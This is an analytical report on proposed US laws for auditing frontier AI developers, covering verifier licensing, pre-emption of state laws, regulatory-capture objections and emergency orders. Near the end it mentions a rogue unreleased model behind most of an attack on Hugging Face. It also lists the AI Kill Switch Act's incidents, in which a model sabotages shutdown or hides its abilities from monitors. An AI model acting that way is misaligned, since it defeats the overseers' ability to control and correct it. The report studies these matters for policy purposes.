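An IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. This would prevent an arrangement like the one for GPT-5.6 Sol, in which OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven to say whether the fixes were adequate. The Under Secretary would receive a summary and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the developer receiving the original report.

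The public would get a redacted copy and a short summary on the developer's website. The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to give reasons for its redactions, and officials could ask the Under Secretary to review any that seemed excessive. The Act does not require the IVO to confirm that the summary is fair, a safeguard that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

The rules for the yearly audit are less clear. One clause entitles officials to see only a redacted version of the auditor's report, but another requires a developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes in redacted form. Congress would need to settle which applies, because a developer's redactions may hide the most important findings.

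#### Keeping the IVOs honest

The developer would choose its IVO, so it would still have an incentive to hire a lenient one, but two provisions of the bill would counter that incentive. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified were found to fall short of the standard, unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. These checks resemble the repeat measurements in the Gujarat pollution experiment, but they would happen only when an official asked for them, not at random.

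The bill shields IVOs from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, and even then the claimant must meet a high standard of proof. It has no similar shield for developers, whom Fathom's plan would protect. One practical reason to protect verifiers is that an organisation as small as METR could never pay damages for a billion-dollar disaster. But the immunity removes one of the penalties that might deter a careless IVO, so deterrence depends more on an Under Secretary's willingness to revoke a licence.

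#### When it would start

The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Developers would then have up to a year to retain an IVO, counted from when the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on a client. If officials used all the time the bill allows, the first IVO might not start until more than 18 months after the law passed. If they licensed nobody, the duty to retain one would never begin. The yearly compliance audit has a firmer deadline of one year after enactment or 90 days after a developer becomes large enough, whichever comes later.

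The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Obernolte and Trahan may have wanted to stop officials from extending the law to small companies. But as training methods become more efficient, a future model could be dangerous even if it were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Congress would then have to pass another law to cover it.

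Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would give whistleblowers no route for reporting violations. According to DLA Piper, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June did protect employees and contractors from retaliation for providing information about AI violations. The lack of a reporting route looks like a serious gap after the dismissals at OpenAI.

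### Testing by the government

The American AI Security Act would give the job to a government agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again before releasing a substantially changed version. They would also hand over information about its training, safety tests and planned use.

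The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more, according to MeriTalk. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could be released because an understaffed agency didn't finish its review in time.

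Gottheimer says that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. He is clearly right about clearances for some weapons research. His bill would also avoid relying on an auditor that needs the developer's fees. But the review is narrower than an IVO's, since it concentrates on dangerous capabilities and happens around release. The NSA might never review a model that a company used only on its own computers.

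The federal government already runs a milder version. Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to develop a framework under which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that this does not authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models. So when Dean Ball complained that the scheme had become a licensing system in practice, he was objecting to officials going beyond the order's text. A separate order that month, against Anthropic's Fable, relied on export controls, and informal negotiations ended it within weeks, as Ramzanali and Lenhart recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Gottheimer's bill would give a developer in that position more certainty, since it at least sets a deadline.

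### What the companies propose

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that the industry regulate itself through a body like FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for it through fees, but they cannot choose a more lenient alternative, as a developer could among competing IVOs. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

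Ramzanali and Lenhart think the comparison with FINRA shows how much frontier AI lacks. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its work. Frontier AI has no equivalent federal law for such a body to enforce. They also cite Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation and found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with government backing. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency with powers over competition and data as well as safety. That would take longer to build than a licensing scheme, and the White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed any new federal rulemaking body for AI, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*.

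The companies commit to less under the White House Accord of 29 September. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it as a call for steps like his own embedded evaluators. But the promises are voluntary, and neither customers nor regulators can enforce them in court. The Accord's practical value may be that six rivals have publicly committed to the same steps, which makes it embarrassing for one of them to refuse an auditor outright.

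Anthropic has made two proposals for what a law should contain. In October it was privately sharing a draft bill with members of Congress. Under the bill, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine frontier developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, and an evaluator that found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it.

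Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferred some of its provisions on auditors, which would have them work continuously and give them better access to information. He thought it was much weaker on rulemaking, which was almost absent, and on emergency powers. He added that a company might sensibly want to limit both if it didn't trust the president to use them fairly. Anthropic had recent reasons for distrust. But with almost no rulemaking, Congress would have to update technical standards itself, in a field where tests go out of date within months.

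Amodei's essay of 30 November is more ambitious and lists five principles for legislation. Three would require developers to assess their models' risks, accept tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. Another would limit the speed of AI research to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors without human work. The last would slow the growth of AI capabilities overall.

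He also rejects the liability protection in Fathom's plan. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

Mowshowitz supports independent audits of the risk assessments but doubts that a law could stop a determined company from gaming them. He cites Anthropic, which wrote a safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 alongside the policy he regards as its real one. An auditor who checked only the SB 53 framework could truthfully report full compliance and learn little about how the company makes decisions. An embedded evaluator would be more likely to notice that staff were working from another document.

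### Pre-emption

The fiercest dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about the state laws it would displace. Republicans had tried for more than a year to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to bar states for ten years from enforcing their AI laws, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a version of it, as Lennett recounts. In December Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that pre-empted state laws before he persuaded Trahan. LawAI notes that Trahan attributed her change of mind to the announcement of what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cyber security.

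Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI systems. It would also have made the largest developers hire licensed auditors every six months, and those duties would have expired after the same three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The July bill would pre-empt state law only on catastrophic-risk disclosure, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. But it has no expiry date, so states could not regulate those subjects until Congress changed the law.

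The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the targets. Laws that protect children, govern how people use AI or apply to businesses generally would stay in force. California's SB 813 might too, because its voluntary scheme imposes no obligation on developers that stay out. State attorneys general could still request reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules.

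Supporters want a single standard. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that the US could fall behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws". The case for one standard is stronger on security and consistency than on cost, since these companies could easily afford several audits. Each extra auditor could leak secrets, and one state might require a developer to publish a finding that another requires it to keep confidential.

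Opponents of pre-emption think states need to be able to act when Congress doesn't. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called tying states' hands "a generational mistake", and the AFL-CIO, the largest American trade union federation, also opposed it. Illinois had passed a compulsory audit requirement before Congress had passed any frontier AI law, which supports their argument. If a permanent federal law proved too weak, no state could pass a stronger one.

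Trahan has since moved closer to the critics' position. In November she was rewriting the bill to override only state laws less strict than the federal one, Politico reported, according to Lau and colleagues. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

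A federal minimum could be hard to apply because courts would have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose a state requires an audit every three months but lets the developer choose any firm, while federal law requires an audit every six months from a licensed IVO. The state law is stricter about frequency but looser about independence. Congress could avoid some of these disputes by comparing laws provision by provision and letting states add to any duty, but developers would then face much of the variety that Houchin objects to.

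Anthropic's position has changed as well. In June it wrote that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. But its October draft bill would have overridden state and local rules on risk disclosure, third-party audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that some members of Congress were very reluctant to pass a bill that put no limits on either state or federal regulation. He also promised to make clearer that states could set standards for independent evaluators. Mowshowitz reproduces his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling",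 in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval.

Neither federal bill is likely to become law in its present form. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but it will compete with several other proposals. Senator Mark Warner wants the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology to lead the testing and verification of models. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and will enter the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards with fines for breaking them. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting systems down instead of auditing them.

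Any of these bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and an override takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, so even a united party would need about 11 Republican senators. If no federal bill becomes law, the first legally required audits of frontier developers in the US will be those Illinois has scheduled for 2028.

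## The regulatory-capture objection

The audits Illinois has scheduled for 2028 will apply only to the largest developers, some of which have been asking Congress for similar rules. Companies rarely ask a government to inspect them, so critics suspect that these ones expect to profit. The critics call this regulatory capture, but they use the phrase for three separate worries, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others. Large developers may write audit rules that only they can afford. Auditors may share the outlook of the companies they examine, or of a single movement. The White House may use audits to pressure companies it dislikes.

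### Why an industry might want regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the rules work mainly for the industry's benefit rather than to protect the public. People now identify the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase there.

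Stigler begins with the government's power to compel people, which companies lack. An industry may want the government to subsidize it, keep out new competitors, hold back rival products or fix prices. Subsidies attract newcomers who claim a share of the money. Barriers to entry don't have this drawback, so Stigler predicts that any industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

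He tested his approach on trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Every state limited truck weights, and the limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways' average haul was longer (so trucks competed with them less) and where more of the roads were well surfaced. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. The railways' interests clearly influenced these rules. But a state that only wanted to protect its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better surfaces, so concern for the public may have played some part too.

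A rule can benefit a company even if the company has to obey it too. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, show that the leading company in a market gains if:

(rise in the market price) > (rise in its own average cost)

Suppose a rule costs the leader $1 per customer and its smaller rivals $8. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $3, the leader makes an extra $2 per customer, even if no rival closes. If the price rises by only 50 cents, the leader loses 50 cents per customer. The leader doesn't need the large cash reserves it would need to ruin its rivals by selling at a loss.

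An audit fee stays roughly the same however many customers a developer has. It doesn't make the next customer more expensive to serve, so it probably won't raise prices directly. But it can lead a small company to close or never start.

Stigler's critics think he claimed too much, and an essay in ProMarket on the article's fiftieth anniversary lists this first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of Stigler's argument, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. Peltzman accepts that a rule may improve health or safety overall but says it can still reduce competition. Large drug companies are far better able than small ones to bear the cost of proving that a new medicine works, and the American banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. Peltzman's version seems the better guide to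 AI audits, since a law could both make the public safer and favour the largest developers.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

The standard example of capture is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly between American cities and what they could charge. It let the 16 airlines already flying keep their routes, and refused nearly 100 petitions for new service before the mid-1970s. When Stigler wrote, it had never allowed a new trunk line (a major long-distance airline).

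The arrangement ended when politicians turned against it. In 1975 the board let charter airlines compete with the regulated ones and let American Airlines cut fares by up to 45%. The experiment went well, and in 1978 Congress ended the board's control of routes and fares, according to the Library of Congress (2022). So a government can undo capture, but here it took four decades.

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson begins his case against AI audits, in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), with the example of the board. The comparison is only partly fair, because the board could forbid an airline to fly, while an auditor under the Illinois law can only report what it finds. The board's history is a better warning about licensing AI models, since an official who can refuse a release can also keep out a competitor.

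The objection also applies to licensing auditors, because Stigler's prediction covered occupations as well as industries. Evaluators stand to gain from any law that makes developers hire them, and they would gain more if the licensing standards kept out new evaluators. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluation, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Their reasons may be excellent, but an established profession would probably give the same reasons for keeping newcomers out.

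### Sacks against Clark

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written in an essay that AI was "more akin to something grown than something made" and that its makers did not fully understand it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought the accusation was convenient for the accelerationists in the White House and for some of Anthropic's competitors. He concluded that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, meant what they said.

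Sincerity doesn't settle the matter, though. Economists talk of "bootleggers and Baptists", after the bootleggers who profited from the alcohol bans that Baptists wanted on moral grounds. Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in his 2023 essay, where the bootleggers are the heads of AI companies who would profit from barriers to competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* uses it too. But one company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, and the critics also have interests. Andreessen invests in technology start-ups, which would benefit if the government didn't regulate them.

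By August 2026 Sacks was attacking the proposal for an AI industry body modelled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he called it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor-vehicle offices known for long queues. He expected models to wait in line for approval while China pulled ahead. This argument against approval before release has much less force against the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, which nobody has to pass before releasing a model.

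Sacks took a different line on 13 September, after Amodei called for slower development. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his reply, which argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and so could slow down whenever they liked. He added that they already had good reason to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack by one of their products could bring enormous lawsuits. If they insisted on their preferred rules first, he said, everyone would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

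Sacks's challenge is fair, but a unilateral slowdown would not last long. According to Tom's Hardware, a September report from Mozilla put the gap between the leading closed American models and their open-weight competitors at just over four months. If the open-weight developers kept up their pace, two companies that stopped on their own would lose their lead in about that time. Honest and cynical developers therefore both have a reason to want rules that bind everyone, so Sacks's test does not distinguish between them.

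The American Conservative makes a subtler argument from the history of American railways. Railway cartels lobbied for laws that made companies publish their rates, so that no member could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators who check whether each developer is keeping to a slower pace would similarly make it hard for any of them to speed up in secret, which supporters of auditors see as a benefit. Whether the result is a cartel depends on what the companies promise. An agreement to hold back models that fail a safety test mainly protects the public, while an agreement to slow all improvement also spares the companies some of the cost of competing, whatever their motives.

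### What a $10 million audit would cost

Erickson's economic argument is that an audit is a fixed cost that a large company can absorb but a start-up can't. Liability for harm, however, grows with what a product does. The table illustrates this with a cheap audit costing $500,000 and an invented one costing $10 million a year, which is more than Brundage and colleagues expect even a very thorough audit to cost.

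| Developer's yearly revenue | $10 million audit | $500,000 audit |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% | 1% |
| $500 million | 2% | 0.1% |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.001% |

The same expensive audit would take up a hundred times as large a share of revenue at a company with $500 million in revenue as at one with $50 billion. A developer with $50 million could hardly afford it. But Illinois's law exempts companies with $500 million or less, so it wouldn't apply to that developer.

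The threshold creates a new problem for companies just below it. If a developer with $499 million in revenue won another $2 million of business, it would owe $10 million for an audit. It might put off growing, or sell itself to a larger company that could easily afford the fee. Lawmakers could reduce this effect by requiring only a cheap audit in the first year or two.

Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a developer can afford. The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit could apply to a company with little more than $50 million in revenue over three years, but only if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time. Three expensive audits would cost it $30 million, which is 60% of its revenue but 3% of its spending. That would be noticeable but unlikely to ruin a company that has raised a billion dollars. For a developer at the threshold for licensed verifiers, the same $30 million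 would be 0.6% of revenue and 0.3% of spending.

Thresholds like these are common in politics. Stigler observed that small firms benefit from regulation more than their size would suggest, because politicians consider the number of companies as well as their sales. When the United States limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received only 3.8%. Critics who cite Stigler against audit rules seldom mention this part of his article.

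A threshold does not fix a shortage of auditors. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, by Amuse on X, compares such a shortage to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. A developer that had just crossed the threshold could run short of money while waiting for an audit, especially if the auditors preferred their existing clients. The FRONTIER Act has a partial safeguard, since the duty to retain a licensed verifier begins only after one with spare capacity exists. It would also require the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, to study the market for assessors every year, which would reveal a shortage but not end it.

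A legal threshold also can't stop customers from asking for more than the law requires. If banks and hospitals got used to seeing a certificate, they might demand one from exempt developers too. Those developers would then have to bear the cost even though no law required it.

### Open-weight developers

Erickson thinks Meta has the most to lose, because it publishes its models and Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend it. But by his own figures Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, enough to pay for 6,000 of the expensive audits in the table. A standard that open-weight models could not meet would hurt Meta much more than the cost of audits.

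If auditors had to confirm that a developer could monitor for misuse and withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could pass, but Meta could not for models that people had downloaded to their own computers. Salop and Scheffman observed that a mandatory product standard can shut out rivals while costing the leading firm almost nothing.

Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe fears that governments will let the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for slower development "very suspicious", since cheap Chinese open-weight models are undercutting American ones. Axios reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic, though rivals, had both been warning American policymakers about those models. Loke still believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones, according to Tom's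 Hardware.

A strict standard might still be justified. Anyone can alter an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, and Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, thinks the likely harm outweighs the benefit to researchers. A rule against such models could therefore protect both the public and Anthropic. One fairer approach would be to test every model as a determined attacker would use it, removing the safeguards on open-weight models and bypassing those on closed models where possible. A harmless open-weight model would then pass, even though its developer could never recall it.

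Revenue thresholds help small open-weight developers, who give their models away and may earn little from them. But they also exempt a company with almost no sales that publishes a dangerous model. If a Chinese developer has already published the model, an American audit law cannot undo the release.

An audit law alone would therefore do little to protect OpenAI and Anthropic from their cheapest competitors. That protection would require Congress to restrict the use of Chinese models, and von Thun opposes closing the market completely. If the companies pushed for broad restrictions without showing that the models were dangerous, that would be better evidence of a commercial motive than their support for audits.

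### Who has lobbied for what

OpenAI's lobbyists are backing provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Microsoft have suggested similar ideas. Google would keep audits voluntary, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly opposes a national AI regulator and Andreessen's political fund opposes AI regulation more generally. This pattern is consistent with Stigler's theory that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit.

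Yet the FRONTIER Act's toughest duties would fall on OpenAI and Anthropic and spare most of their smaller competitors, so the bill would be a poor way for the two companies to raise rivals' costs. OpenAI probably has more to gain from the part of the bill that would displace state laws on the same subjects.

State politics also suggests that companies gain more by weakening rules than by toughening them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers laws up to June 2026, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed to gain support, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. This pattern is consistent with capture by companies that wanted an easy rule for themselves rather than a hard one for others. But it doesn't prove that lobbying was the cause, because a cautious legislature might also prefer practices that companies had already tried.

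The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill shows how hard it is to judge a company by its motives. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports that the critic Nathan Calvin listed actions that seemed at odds with the company's principles, including a draft that would displace much state law. Amodei replied with a list of steps that had disadvantaged Anthropic, such as delaying its Mythos model and supporting export controls. He admitted that someone could find an ulterior motive for every one of them. If no conduct could count against the charge of capture, we learn little about Anthropic from it.

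Support for testing extends beyond companies. About three-quarters of Californians said in the spring of 2026 that the government should require tests of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. That support predates the summer's attacks by AI agents, but it doesn't settle which kind of test lawmakers should choose.

### Auditors with a shared outlook

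Sacks also told Amodei and Altman to stop pretending that METR was independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Erickson adds that the Anthropic investors Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund AI safety advocacy, and he expects any new agency to take its advice from groups with the same donors. According to The American Conservative, METR gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

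Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he wants more regulation. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who works in the same office, has the same skills and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one of them. Bank supervisors can work inside a bank because the law puts them there and backs them with large fines. Without that, Karpf expects embedded evaluators to be either future employees or "glorified apprentices".

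These critics expect different mistakes. An evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a reason to be lenient, while one from a movement that fears AI may overestimate the danger. METR could make both mistakes if it were lenient with Anthropic and harsh with everyone else, which seems to be what Sacks means when he objects to "those same evaluators" policing competitors.

The public record can't settle the regulatory-capture objection. METR staff helped produce a damaging account of OpenAI's agents. METR questioned the methods behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low, according to Mowshowitz. The two companies had different problems, so the difference in tone may be entirely deserved. A better test would give a second team the same evidence without the developer's name and see whether it reached the same verdict. That could work for test results and logs, although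 people in such a small field might guess the developer anyway.

A shared outlook may do more damage by narrowing what auditors check than by biasing their findings. An auditor could, for example, report honestly on biological weapons but never check whether a model treats job applicants fairly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect AI companies more than the public. According to Broadband Breakfast, a September paper co-written by the centre's Miranda Bogen warns of capture and "regulatory moats", meaning rules that keep competitors out. It also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and may miss harms to civil rights.

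Recruiting auditors from outside the effective altruism movement would help, but they can have other conflicts of interest. Accenture, which Anthropic also hired, is not part of the movement, but it has business ties to Anthropic. Those ties are a more ordinary conflict of interest, and probably a larger one.

### Pressure from the White House

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more worried that the government will bully companies than that companies will capture the government. Stigler also allowed for this possibility, writing that a state might single out an industry and use it for "alien purposes".

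Cato's main example is the export-control order against Anthropic. Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, has said the administration will probably use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate". No statute defines when officials may act or requires them to publish their reasons, so the company has no clear way to challenge them in court. Cato fears that a president could call a model dangerous when his real complaint is that it is "too woke".

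This is a serious problem, but it arose without any compulsory audit. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) describes the present voluntary testing as ad hoc, with the White House making the final decisions. He adds that CAISI, the federal testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Sexton wants compulsory vetting, while Cato wants limits on officials. Congress could do both by requiring tests and making officials publish their criteria, meet deadlines, give written reasons and defend them in court.

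In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball offers a more charitable account of the administration. He attributes its actions to rapid progress in AI, not to what anyone has said about it. If he is right, officials were improvising rather than retaliating, though that would be little comfort to a company that received an unexplained order. Ball also doubts that published criteria would last, because a standard written in June might be irrelevant by September.

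Audits could give officials new ways to pressure AI companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary with a grudge against a company could repeatedly order extra assessments of its models, or hint that its verifier's licence was at risk, without issuing an order against the company. Limits on officials therefore need to cover how they treat auditors as well as developers.

### Having no rule also favours the incumbents

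Small developers can suffer from a lack of audits too. Brundage and colleagues observe that doubts about whether AI is trustworthy discourage people from using it. A hospital that can't judge the safety of a model will probably buy from a company it has heard of. A newcomer with a safer model has no good way to prove it, but a certificate from a respected auditor might persuade the hospital to consider the newcomer's model. Voluntary testing may also favour well-connected developers, because evaluators with little time are likely to spend it on the most famous models.

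Erickson's alternative, product liability, has a similar weakness. A small developer could cause far more harm than it could ever pay for, while a large one can afford years of litigation. Insurance would help, but insurers would probably need audits to price it. Congress could have both audits and liability. Erickson complained that Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, but Amodei has since argued for keeping it.

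The reply only works for audits that newcomers can afford, because a certificate that costs a fifth of a company's revenue won't help it compete. The reply would be stronger if audits were cheap and voluntary for small developers but thorough and compulsory for the largest, provided the cheap certificate stated clearly how little it covered.

### What would count as evidence of capture

A large developer's support for an audit law is weak evidence of its motives, because a sincere company and a selfish one might both support it. The details of the law would be better evidence. Lobbying would be suspicious if the developer sought a requirement that it already met, that smaller rivals could not meet, and that had no clear connection to any danger.

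Auditor licensing would also leave a record. If the government kept rejecting competent applicants while developers waited months for an appointment, the comparison with the Civil Aeronautics Board would become much stronger. Signs of favouritism by auditors might include different verdicts on similar evidence, or evaluators taking jobs at companies they had treated leniently. The clearest sign of political pressure would be very different treatment of two models with similar test results, especially if officials refused to explain why.

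A fall in the number of new developers would be harder to interpret, because chip prices could also cause it. Researchers could instead compare companies just above and just below a $500 million revenue threshold for audits, since these companies pay similar prices for chips. If an unusually large number stopped growing just below the threshold, or sold themselves to larger rivals shortly before reaching it, the audit requirement would be a likely cause.

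## What a finding can set off: orders to slow or stop

An auditor can report that a model is dangerous, but someone else has to act on the report. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, quoted in Broadband Breakfast, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation. Mowshowitz supports Amodei's call for compulsory audits but also wants to know what would give them "teeth".

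In the United States, the developer usually decides what to do after a bad result. It might make the model refuse certain tasks, disclose the behaviour or postpone the release, according to NPR. Patricia Paskov of AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the developer decides whether to release the model. An outside auditor cannot require another round of testing.

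### From a finding to an order

People use the word "pause" for several quite different responses.

| Response | What changes | What continues | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Customers, investors and officials can read the finding | Training, release and use | Not applicable |
| Required fix | The developer repairs a fault and someone retests the model | Usually training and use | The model passes the retest |
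| Delayed release | The public waits for the model | Training, and often use inside the company | The developer or an official approves the release |
| Slower pace | Each new model takes longer to arrive | Training and use | The rule expires or changes |
| Emergency pause | Training, release or use stops at short notice | Whatever the order leaves out | Whoever gave the order lifts it, or a court does |

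Publishing an audit's findings puts pressure on a developer but doesn't change the model. From 2028, Illinois will require developers to publish summaries of their audits, as MINT Research notes, and a bad summary might worry customers or help someone suing the company. Requiring a fix is more direct, but whoever requires it has to say how the developer can prove the fault is gone, which is especially hard if the fault is deception.

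Delaying a release protects the public from misuse but does nothing about a model that is dangerous inside the company, such as the unreleased one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. In *Send Them In*, the writer Anton Leicht argues that many of the worst risks come from decisions about how to set up training, so the most important time for a government to step in might be long before release. He therefore wants outsiders stationed at the companies at all times.

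Many people who want AI to develop more slowly do not want it to stop. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who writes about AI safety, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not adding a rocket engine. Amodei wants pacing but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Nobody has settled who should hear about a finding first. CNBC lists the reporting structure among the open questions about embedded evaluators. Under a voluntary agreement, the government may learn only what the developer chooses to share. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and monitored the situation, according to *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*, a Reuters report on Congressman Ted Lieu's website.

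The FRONTIER Act would send a licensed verifier's findings directly to officials. But officials who know of a danger need the power to act on it. Ramzanali and Lenhart note that Anthropic's draft bill set such a high threshold for blocking a model that critics doubted anyone would ever use that power. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed plan for an emergency order is the *AI Kill Switch Act*, H.R. 9917, which Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to cut off individual users, stop a model from answering anyone, or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules within 90 days.

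The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue requirement could exempt a new model, because a model released this year earned nothing last year. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, which the bill requires every year. A simpler fix would be for Congress to count the revenue from all of a company's models.

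A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. The incidents are:

- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- A model's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
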